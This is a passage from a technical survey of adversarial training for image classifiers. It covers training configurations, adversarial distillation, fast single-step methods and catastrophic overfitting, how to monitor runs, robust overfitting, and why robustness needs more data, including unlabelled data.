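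*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes its results to combining weight averaging, larger networks and SiLU activations. RobustBench lists the paper's WideResNet-34-20 at 56.8% robust accuracy without extra data, compared with 54.4% for the same architecture from Pang and colleagues. Network size cannot explain that difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight averaging.

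### A complete configuration

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these settings for CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
| Training attack | 10 PGD steps of size 2/255 |
| Loss | TRADES, β = 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | Decay 0.995 |
| Optimiser | SGD with Nesterov momentum 0.9 |
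| Weight decay | 0.0005 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cyclic, with cosine annealing |
| Learning rate | 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million, 0.1 for 300 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 for up to 10 million images, 2,048 for more |
| Network | WideResNet with SiLU |

Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, and Nesterov's version adjusts for where the carried-over part is about to move the weights. Cosine annealing lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve. The largest network trained this way has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, but its training also used 300 million synthetic images.

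Most of these settings come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which tested several of them with one million synthetic images. Robustness peaked at β = 5 and fell at larger values. Label smoothing of 0.2 slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. The best β depends on the dataset, and the same paper uses 6 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 8 for TinyImageNet. Batch sizes of 128 or 256 are more common when training on only the original CIFAR-10 images.

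### ImageNet and vision transformers

Adversarial training on ImageNet rarely starts from random weights, because each epoch takes so much compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) starts from networks with strong pre-training and trains them adversarially for 50 epochs, with heavy augmentation (random alterations to the training images), a weight decay of 0.05 and label smoothing of 0.1. Neither a larger nor a smaller weight decay helped. Doubling the label smoothing raised robustness by 0.2 points for a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine) and lowered it by 0.2 points for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

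Vision transformers need a different optimiser, even on small images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) kept most of the CIFAR-10 recipe but replaced SGD with Lion, which uses only the sign of a smoothed gradient. The transformer reached 94.4% clean accuracy with Lion and 75.1% with SGD, while a WideResNet's results hardly changed. The weight decay of 0.5 is less extreme than a comparison with 0.0005 suggests, because the learning rate, only 0.0001, multiplies it at each step.

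They also lowered β to 3 and raised label smoothing to 0.4, though neither change improved robustness much. AutoAttack accuracy was 71.3% at β = 3 and 71.0% at β = 5, so the main benefit of the lower β was an extra point of clean accuracy. AutoAttack accuracy was about 71% with any smoothing from 0.1 to 0.4. Longer training and a larger network helped more. After 10,000 epochs, the larger transformer reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack, slightly better than the best WideResNet.

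### Learning from a robust teacher

A network this large may be too slow for a phone or a camera. Adversarial distillation trains a small "student" network on attacked images, using a robust "teacher" network's probabilities as targets instead of the correct labels. A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student, and some strong teachers make the student worse.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to images that the student is too small to learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and collected the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong at their most robust point in training. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so bad images or wrong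 labels do not fully explain the problem.

A two-class example shows why the teacher's confidence matters. If the student gives the correct label a probability p and the teacher gives it q, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score is p − q. Suppose the student has extracted no useful features from an image, so p = 0.5. If q is also 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If q is 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, and the student can reduce its loss only by memorising accidental details of that image. Ordinary adversarial training sets q = 1, which strengthens the gradient slightly, to −0.5.

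Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer student that cannot represent one of the useful features. The memorised noise eventually outweighs what the student has properly learned if the teacher is confident, but not if the teacher is uncertain. Their experiments on real images are consistent with this. The best predictor they propose for a teacher's usefulness is its entropy (how evenly it spreads its probabilities) on the images that the student cannot learn, with higher entropy being better.

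How well a network teaches another can depend on when it stopped training. When Lee and Chung used a copy from a network's most robust epoch to teach a new network of the same kind, the student overfitted less than with ordinary adversarial training. A copy from the last epoch, which had already overfitted, made the student's overfitting worse.

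## Faster training with single-step attacks, and its sudden failures

Nearly all the extra computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so taking fewer attack steps is the obvious way to save time. Models trained on plain FGSM had already failed against PGD. In 2019 and 2020, researchers found versions of single-step training that worked and needed close to the same computation as ordinary training, but the models could lose all their robustness within a fraction of an epoch.

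### Counting the passes

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per batch, which computes the predictions and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that K-step training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times as much for ten steps.

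The real figure is often lower than 11 times, because an attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights. In most layers, three calculations take about the same amount of work: the layer's output, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights. A weight update needs all three, and an attack step needs only the first two. Ten attack steps and one update then take 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units of work, compared with 3 for ordinary training, or about 7.7 times as much. A program that computes the weight gradients at every attack step and discards them does the full 11 times as much. An estimate of nine times for ten steps falls between these two figures, as does the ten times that *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) gives for multi-step training.

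By this count, two-step training should take 2.3 to 3 times as long as ordinary training, and seven-step training 5.7 to 8 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues measured 2.5 and 6.4 times on CIFAR-100, within these ranges. Seven-step training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor, and two earlier ImageNet projects had used 53 and 128 processors.

### Free adversarial training

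A backward pass that computes the weight gradients can also produce the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. Shafahi and colleagues use both gradients from the same pass:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch (zero at the very start).
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the images.
3. Update the weights.
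4. Move each entry of δ by ε in the direction of its image gradient's sign, and clip it to between −ε and ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch, m times in all, and then load the next batch.

The number of epochs is divided by m, so the total number of passes stays the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, 80 epochs of ordinary training become ten epochs with eight updates on each batch.

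The saving has drawbacks. The program computes each attack before a weight update and uses it afterwards, so the attack is always slightly out of date. The network also trains on the same images several times in a row, and clean accuracy falls as m grows.

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 gave 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while seven-step PGD training gave 87.3% and 45.8% respectively. Free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD training. With m = 2, free training's robust accuracy was only 33.9%.

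Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how attacks transfer from robust models, trained its robust models this way. But work on the next method showed that free training's speed advantage over PGD depends on the rest of the training setup.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training worked when FGSM training didn't, since both take full steps of size ε. One difference was the starting point. FGSM starts from the original image, while free training starts from the previous perturbation. A perturbation made for one batch has no obvious value for the next, so Wong and colleagues guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their method, often called FGSM-RS, works as follows:

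1. Add a random offset between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this noisy image.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, with α = 1.25ε.
4. Clip the offsets to between −ε and ε.
5. Update the weights on the resulting image.

With ε = 8 and α = 10, a pixel that starts at an offset of −5 and has a positive gradient ends at +5. One that starts at +3 would reach 13, so the program clips it to 8. Each batch needs two forward and backward passes, one pair for the attack and one for the update. An epoch took 25.4 seconds, compared with 104.9 for seven-step PGD and 13.1 for free training, which counts each repeat of a batch towards its epochs. These times match the expected ratio of 2 to 8 to 1.

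The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

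The method trailed PGD training by 4.6 points in Wong and colleagues' own table, so their claim that it is equally effective is too generous. Its advantage is speed. All the runs in the table used a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic, two techniques from a competition to speed up ordinary training. With them, FGSM-RS reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while PGD training and free training each needed 17. Free training was no faster than PGD training because it benefited less from the new schedule. Its ten passes through the data, with eight updates on each batch, took as much computation as ten epochs of seven-step PGD.

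Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to confirm that FGSM-RS training produced real robustness, at least on small networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, they verified 96.8% of digits for a network trained with FGSM-RS and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, FGSM-RS reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four processors, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

### Catastrophic overfitting

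The two rows with 0.0% are examples of catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues named. The network suddenly loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. Unlike robust overfitting, which is gradual and affects only test images, catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case while training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Clean accuracy usually rises as well. Someone who logs only the training loss and the accuracy on training attacks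 would think the run had suddenly improved.

A random start raises the ε at which training fails but doesn't remove the problem. Plain FGSM training worked for ε up to 6/255, and FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the FGSM-RS network had 0% robust accuracy.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding variety, since plain FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε and the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD attacks after pushing every offset out to −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so intermediate offsets can't be essential. Free training is further evidence, since its offsets start at zero and move by ε, so they can only be −ε, 0 or ε.

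Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with d pixel values, the typical ℓ2 length of an FGSM-RS perturbation is about

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}-\tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the offset is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7. With α = 16, the setting that collapsed in the table, every offset ends at the limit whatever its starting point, so it is as long as a full FGSM step of 8. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances.

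If this is right, a smaller FGSM step should work just as well without randomness, and it did. When each run was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM reached 45.4% robust accuracy with a step of 7 and 36.4% with a step of 8, while FGSM-RS reached 45.6%. But the step can't be made too small, because shorter training attacks leave the outer part of the perturbation set unprotected.

### Keeping the loss linear

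Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by comparing the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η nearby in the perturbation set. The cosine between the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, as they would for a linear loss, and 0 if they are at right angles. It dropped sharply at the moment of collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misalignment to the training loss:

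$$\lambda\,\big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big)$$

GradAlign prevented collapse in CIFAR-10 tests, even at large ε, and its results came close to those of ten-step PGD training. But it is slow because it has to differentiate a gradient. Huang and colleagues report that it takes about five times as long as ordinary training, which cancels much of the time saved by using a single step.

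*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, a remedy that needs less computation. It draws the initial noise from a range wider than ε and treats it as part of the image instead of part of the attack, so it does not clip the perturbation back to ε afterwards. The resulting perturbations are longer, which seems to conflict with the idea that shorter ones are safer. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) may reconcile the two, as it reports that noise added to the image prevents collapse by making the loss more linear locally, and not through the usual benefits of more varied data. If so, GradAlign and N-FGSM produce the same effect, but N-FGSM does not need the extra gradient.

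Later remedies mostly adjust the attack's step size, its starting point or the training loss (You and Lee, 2025, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*). Huang and colleagues, who adjusted the step size, sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient size and found that the loss surface became distorted first around the tenth of images with the largest gradients. Their method takes smaller steps on such images and larger steps on the rest, and adds almost no computation.

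### The backdoor account

A backdoor is planted in a network by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of its training images, so that the network learns to give a certain label whenever it detects the trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that training with FGSM accidentally creates something similar. In their account, the perturbations for each class share a faint pattern, and the network learns to predict the label from that pattern instead of from the image's content. This extends the older idea of label leaking to explain catastrophic overfitting as a whole.

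For their main evidence, they added a term to FGSM-RS training that pushes each attack away from the average attack on its class. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34.0%. They also tried a standard way to remove backdoors, training a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch. This restored normal training, but the collapse tended to return. Collapsed networks also had a few weights far from their layer's average, and penalising such outliers was a more lasting remedy that kept all three runs stable. In the same setup, all three GradAlign runs collapsed, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's success at large ε seems to depend on the training settings.

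This account is plausible but not settled. A penalty that targets class patterns prevents collapse, but so do many unrelated penalties, so its success is only modest support. Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks on different classes were easy to tell apart in a stable network and overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one, which is the opposite of what a strong class-specific trigger would produce. They explain this by proposing that the trigger is a weak component of the perturbation.

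*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, looks at which images the network learns such shortcuts from. The researchers split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct label and doubled ε for one group at a time. The network could tolerate this for the most confident group, but larger attacks on the least confident group, mostly images it already got wrong, could trigger a collapse. When the network can't yet use an image's content, it probably has little to learn from except the perturbation.

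### Choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, blame the fixed size of the training attack for the collapse. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, with FGSM at other sizes. Accuracy was high against changes of 6 brightness levels but dropped sharply against changes of 2. The network had learned to resist the attack only near the size used in training, which they call epsilon overfitting.

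Their method estimates where along the attack direction the loss peaks. Let g be the image gradient at the starting point and p the list of its signs. Moving along p, the loss initially rises at a rate of p·g, which equals ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute entries of g. After a trial step of size α, the gradient is g′ and the rate is p·g′. If the rate changes steadily, it reaches zero at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

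For example, if the loss rises at a rate of 1 at the start and falls at a rate of 1 after 8 brightness levels, the peak is at 4, and a full FGSM step would overshoot it. If the loss is linear, the rate doesn't change and the formula gives an infinite step, so SORA caps the step at 2ε.

The calculation is second-order because it uses the change in the gradient, but it needs no extra passes, since g is already computed for the attack and g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights. SORA keeps a running average of the ratio over past batches, replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, and applies the result to the next batch. It then draws a separate random step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value, so that the attack does not always use the same size.

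On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the adjustment hardly mattered. It mattered a great deal on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. A method that has never collapsed on CIFAR-10 may therefore still collapse on new data.

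### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training often compare methods that used different networks, schedules and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, re-implemented more than twenty methods in one program and ran them under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, each method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and label smoothing of 0.4, with no extra data. The program tests the network on 1,000 held-out images during training and keeps the version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table gives averages over three runs.

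| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT (plain FGSM) | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

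NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images across a whole batch. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, removes label information during training.

NuAT beats plain PGD training (PGD-AT) by almost six points in less than half the time, but the comparison is misleading because NuAT seems to have used weight averaging and plain PGD-AT did not. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but their table lists PGD-AT both with and without it. Memory use suggests that plain PGD-AT was the only exception. It needed 1.30 GB, while FGSM-AT and averaged PGD-AT both needed 1.39 GB, and the same gap appears on a larger dataset. A later paper by Pan also describes the benchmark's FGSM-AT result as one that averaging had rescued.

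The last row is therefore the fair comparison for the fast methods. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of it in 42% of the time, which is still a good result. Averaging alone improved PGD training by 6.2 points and added about 1% to the time.

The averages also don't show how reliable a method is. The standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for FGSM-RS and 25.3 for ELLE, presumably because some of ELLE's runs collapsed. NuAT was stable on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for averaged PGD training.

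### Weight drift that the loss barely registers

Most of these accounts concern the attack or the shape of the loss around an image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, using the benchmark's settings, and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in each of three runs.

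Within 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the FGSM training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM no longer pointed in a harmful direction. PGD-10 accuracy with the averaged weights stayed at 44–46% throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

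$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

At each point on the line, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the loss. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on all twelve lines, six from before the collapse and six from after. On the six later lines, PGD-10 accuracy fell by a relative 69–77%, mostly in the last part of the line. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed weights. Pan concludes that the weights drift across a nearly flat region of the loss, and that training doesn't bring them back because the loss barely changes there.

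The weight average resists collapse partly because it changes slowly. Its decay is 0.9995, so after 100 batches about 95% of it still comes from weights that predate those batches. Delay can't explain everything, though, because in seven of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark that collapsed, the average never did. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the run itself. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine.

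If the averaged weights are still robust, the program can go back to them. Under Pan's rule, it checks PGD-10 accuracy on the 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It resets at most five times and waits at least three epochs between resets. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and in every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch, so a threshold of 8 separates the two.

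Pan applied the rule to a new single-step method with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%, level with averaged PGD training. A run took about one hour instead of two.

The four protected runs are weak evidence that the resets prevented collapse, because only one of them triggered a reset. The other run that had collapsed without the rule avoided collapse for another reason. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the program can change which runs collapse. Four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A controlled comparison on the run that triggered a reset is better evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, it finished at 50.6%. With a threshold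 of 10 points, it followed the same path until the collapse, reset one epoch later, and finished at 7.9%, because by then the average was contaminated too.

Resetting fails in other cases as well:

- With plain FGSM training, the rule gave 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark's FGSM-AT. The drift there has a consistent direction, so after each reset the weights drift the same way and pull the average with them. Without a limit, the program reset 68 times in 100 epochs.
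- A cheaper version of Pan's method, with strong penalties but one fewer forward pass, never settled into a robust region. All three runs ended below 8%, since there was nothing good to return to.
- One run collapsed without any drop on the held-out images, so the rule had nothing to detect.

### How to monitor a run

The basic check is to run a multi-step attack at least once per epoch on a fixed set of images that the network doesn't train on. Using a thousand images and ten PGD steps is enough to detect most collapses and takes little compute compared with training. Using fewer steps can be worse than not checking, because short attacks also fail to find a collapsed network's weaknesses. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the real robustness disappeared.

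Logging clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack also helps, because when training fails, both usually rise suddenly while accuracy under PGD falls. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not enough to identify a failure, since Pan saw gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

Checking once per epoch reveals the collapse only after it has happened. Teymourian and colleagues propose an earlier signal, PertAlign, the cosine between the two image gradients that SORA uses. It needs almost no extra computation, so the program can log it at every batch. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Pan's cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack gave a longer warning, falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse. However, computing it requires running PGD.

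The training program should save regular checkpoints and keep the averaged weights so that it can return to them when a warning appears. In one of Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM runs, stopping before the collapse preserved 38.9% robust accuracy, which would otherwise have ended at zero. Averaged weights need their batch-normalisation statistics recomputed before testing, as Pan's averaged networks did no better than guessing with the old ones.

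The final test should use a stronger attack on images that played no part in choosing the model. In the run whose failure Pan's rule did not detect, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images was 59% at the end and the cosine of 0.85 looked normal, but the network correctly classified only 25.6% of test images after 50 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy on the test set was 92.6%, compared with about 80% for runs of the same method that did not fail.

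## Overfitting, extra data and the returns to scale

Multi-step training rarely collapses the way single-step training can, but it gradually overfits. After a certain point, further training makes the network more robust on the training images but less robust on new ones. Stopping early limits this loss of robustness, and enough extra images almost eliminate it. This is why the most robust CIFAR-10 networks now train on millions of synthetic images.

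### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image classifier's test error usually keeps falling or levels off during long training, even after the classifier fits the training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that long adversarial training can make a classifier less robust on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with ε = 8/255, lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and tracked the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) under ten-step PGD. Robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose for the rest of the run, reaching 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

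The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues continued training a public robust network on ImageNet, and its final error fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit, robustness declined less, with error rising from 28.4% to 31.1%.

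Overfitting starts just after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tried several gentler schedules. The error curves became smoother but still turned upwards, and their lowest points were higher than with one sharp drop. Smaller networks didn't help either. Wider networks reached a lower minimum robust error, but the error then rose at every width.

### Early stopping

The remedy that worked was to hold out 1,000 training images, attack them regularly during training, and keep the version of the network that makes the fewest errors on the attacked images. With a ResNet-18, this gave a robust error of 46.9% on test images. Choosing the version by its robust error on the test images, which would not be a fair test, gave 46.7%.

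Rice and colleagues compared this with standard ways to reduce overfitting, using the best setting they found for each. The methods included cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
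| Weight decay | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Even with them, the error varied so much late in training that choosing a good version of the model still mattered.

Early stopping also changed how some newer methods compared with plain PGD training. The published robust error for TRADES, 43.4%, came from a network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, with the same architecture and tested with the same attack, reached 42.3% when they stopped it at the right time.

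### What goes wrong late in training

By the end of a long CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy is nearly 60 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The network must be memorising a great deal. Researchers still disagree about why this memorisation does so much harm.

Lee and Chung attribute the overfitting to images that a network is too small to learn robustly and can fit only by memorising accidental details. They reconstructed such images from a ResNet-18's internal activity to see what it had extracted from them. The reconstructions showed noise and distorted shapes, while those of images that the network could learn still showed a recognisable object.

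This mechanism is plausible, but the number of such images poorly predicts the size of the decline. Only 1,697 of the 50,000 training images are of this kind for a WideResNet-28-10, yet the one that Rice and colleagues trained still lost about eight points. The experiments behind MART suggest that hard images can also help, because robustness fell sharply when training stopped attacking the images that the network misclassified. Both results could hold if hard images are useful early in training and harmful later.

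Another explanation is that late training settles into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Adversarial weight perturbation improves robustness by steering training towards flatter regions, and weight averaging probably helps for a similar reason. These results show that flatness is useful, but they don't show that sharpness is the original cause. The two explanations may describe the same process, since memorising the noise in individual images probably requires finely tuned weights.

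Overfitting depends on the training attack too. Networks trained with BETA hardly decline late in training, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also reports, although they train on the same images as the networks that overfit. A shortage of data therefore can't be the only cause of overfitting.

### How many examples robustness needs

A shortage of data is still the most widely held explanation, and it has theoretical support. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noted that a wide network could correctly classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of unattacked test images correctly, so it had enough data to recognise objects but perhaps not enough to do so under attack.

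They studied this in a simple model with two classes, in which each example is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is standard Gaussian noise, and θ\* is an unknown vector of length √d, so its entries typically have size 1. The noise level σ can be up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

A single labelled example (x, y) is enough to train a good ordinary classifier, which uses w = yx as its weights and predicts the sign of w·x′ for a new example x′. The margin on a new example averages about d, and its random part has a typical size of σ²√d, which is also proportional to d because σ grows as d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small, the random part is smaller than the average, so the classifier is usually right however large d is.

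An attacker who can change each number by ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise of size σ, so the loss of margin is roughly 0.8εσd. This grows as d^(5/4), faster than the margin itself, and in high dimensions the attacker wins. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The margin then survives if n is at least of the order of ε²σ², which at the highest allowed noise level means

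$$n \;\sim\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. The data requirement also depends on ε² and the constants, so robust learning need not take 55 times as much data. In an invented case with d = 3,072, σ = 4.5 and ε = 0.25, the classifier built from one example gets about 0.4% of new examples wrong without an attack and about 42% wrong under attack. Averaging four examples brings the error under attack below 1%. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with d. With sixteen times as many dimensions, and σ at the same multiple of d^(1/4), the requirement would be about four times as large.

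Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm can do much better. Any classifier learned from fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has a robust error close to 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. In the proof, the attacker uses the training examples to make the best possible guess at θ\*, then subtracts it from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples. When examples are few, the guess has entries small enough for the attack to stay within ε. With more examples, the entries grow and the attack exceeds ε.

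The result depends on the kind of data, and photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In a second model, where every entry is either +1 or −1, rounding each entry undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits resemble this model, and adding a fixed rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed. The same layer made no real difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

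### Unlabelled images

Labelling images is expensive, but robustness mostly requires that predictions stay the same near each image, and a network can learn that without knowing the correct label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model all the additional examples can be unlabelled. The classifier needs only as many labels as it would for ordinary accuracy. Their method has three steps:

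1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 images selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Compared with the original TRADES network, robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. A network trained on the same images without attacks had 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra images improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

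The guessed labels worked almost as well as true ones. SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, so the two could be compared. Switching to the true labels improved robustness by at most one point.

The relevance of the extra data matters more. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled examples carry information about the classes, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images on CIFAR-10 gained 1.8 points, but the further down the Tiny Images collection one searches, the fewer pictures show one of the ten classes. The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures.

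### Images from generative models

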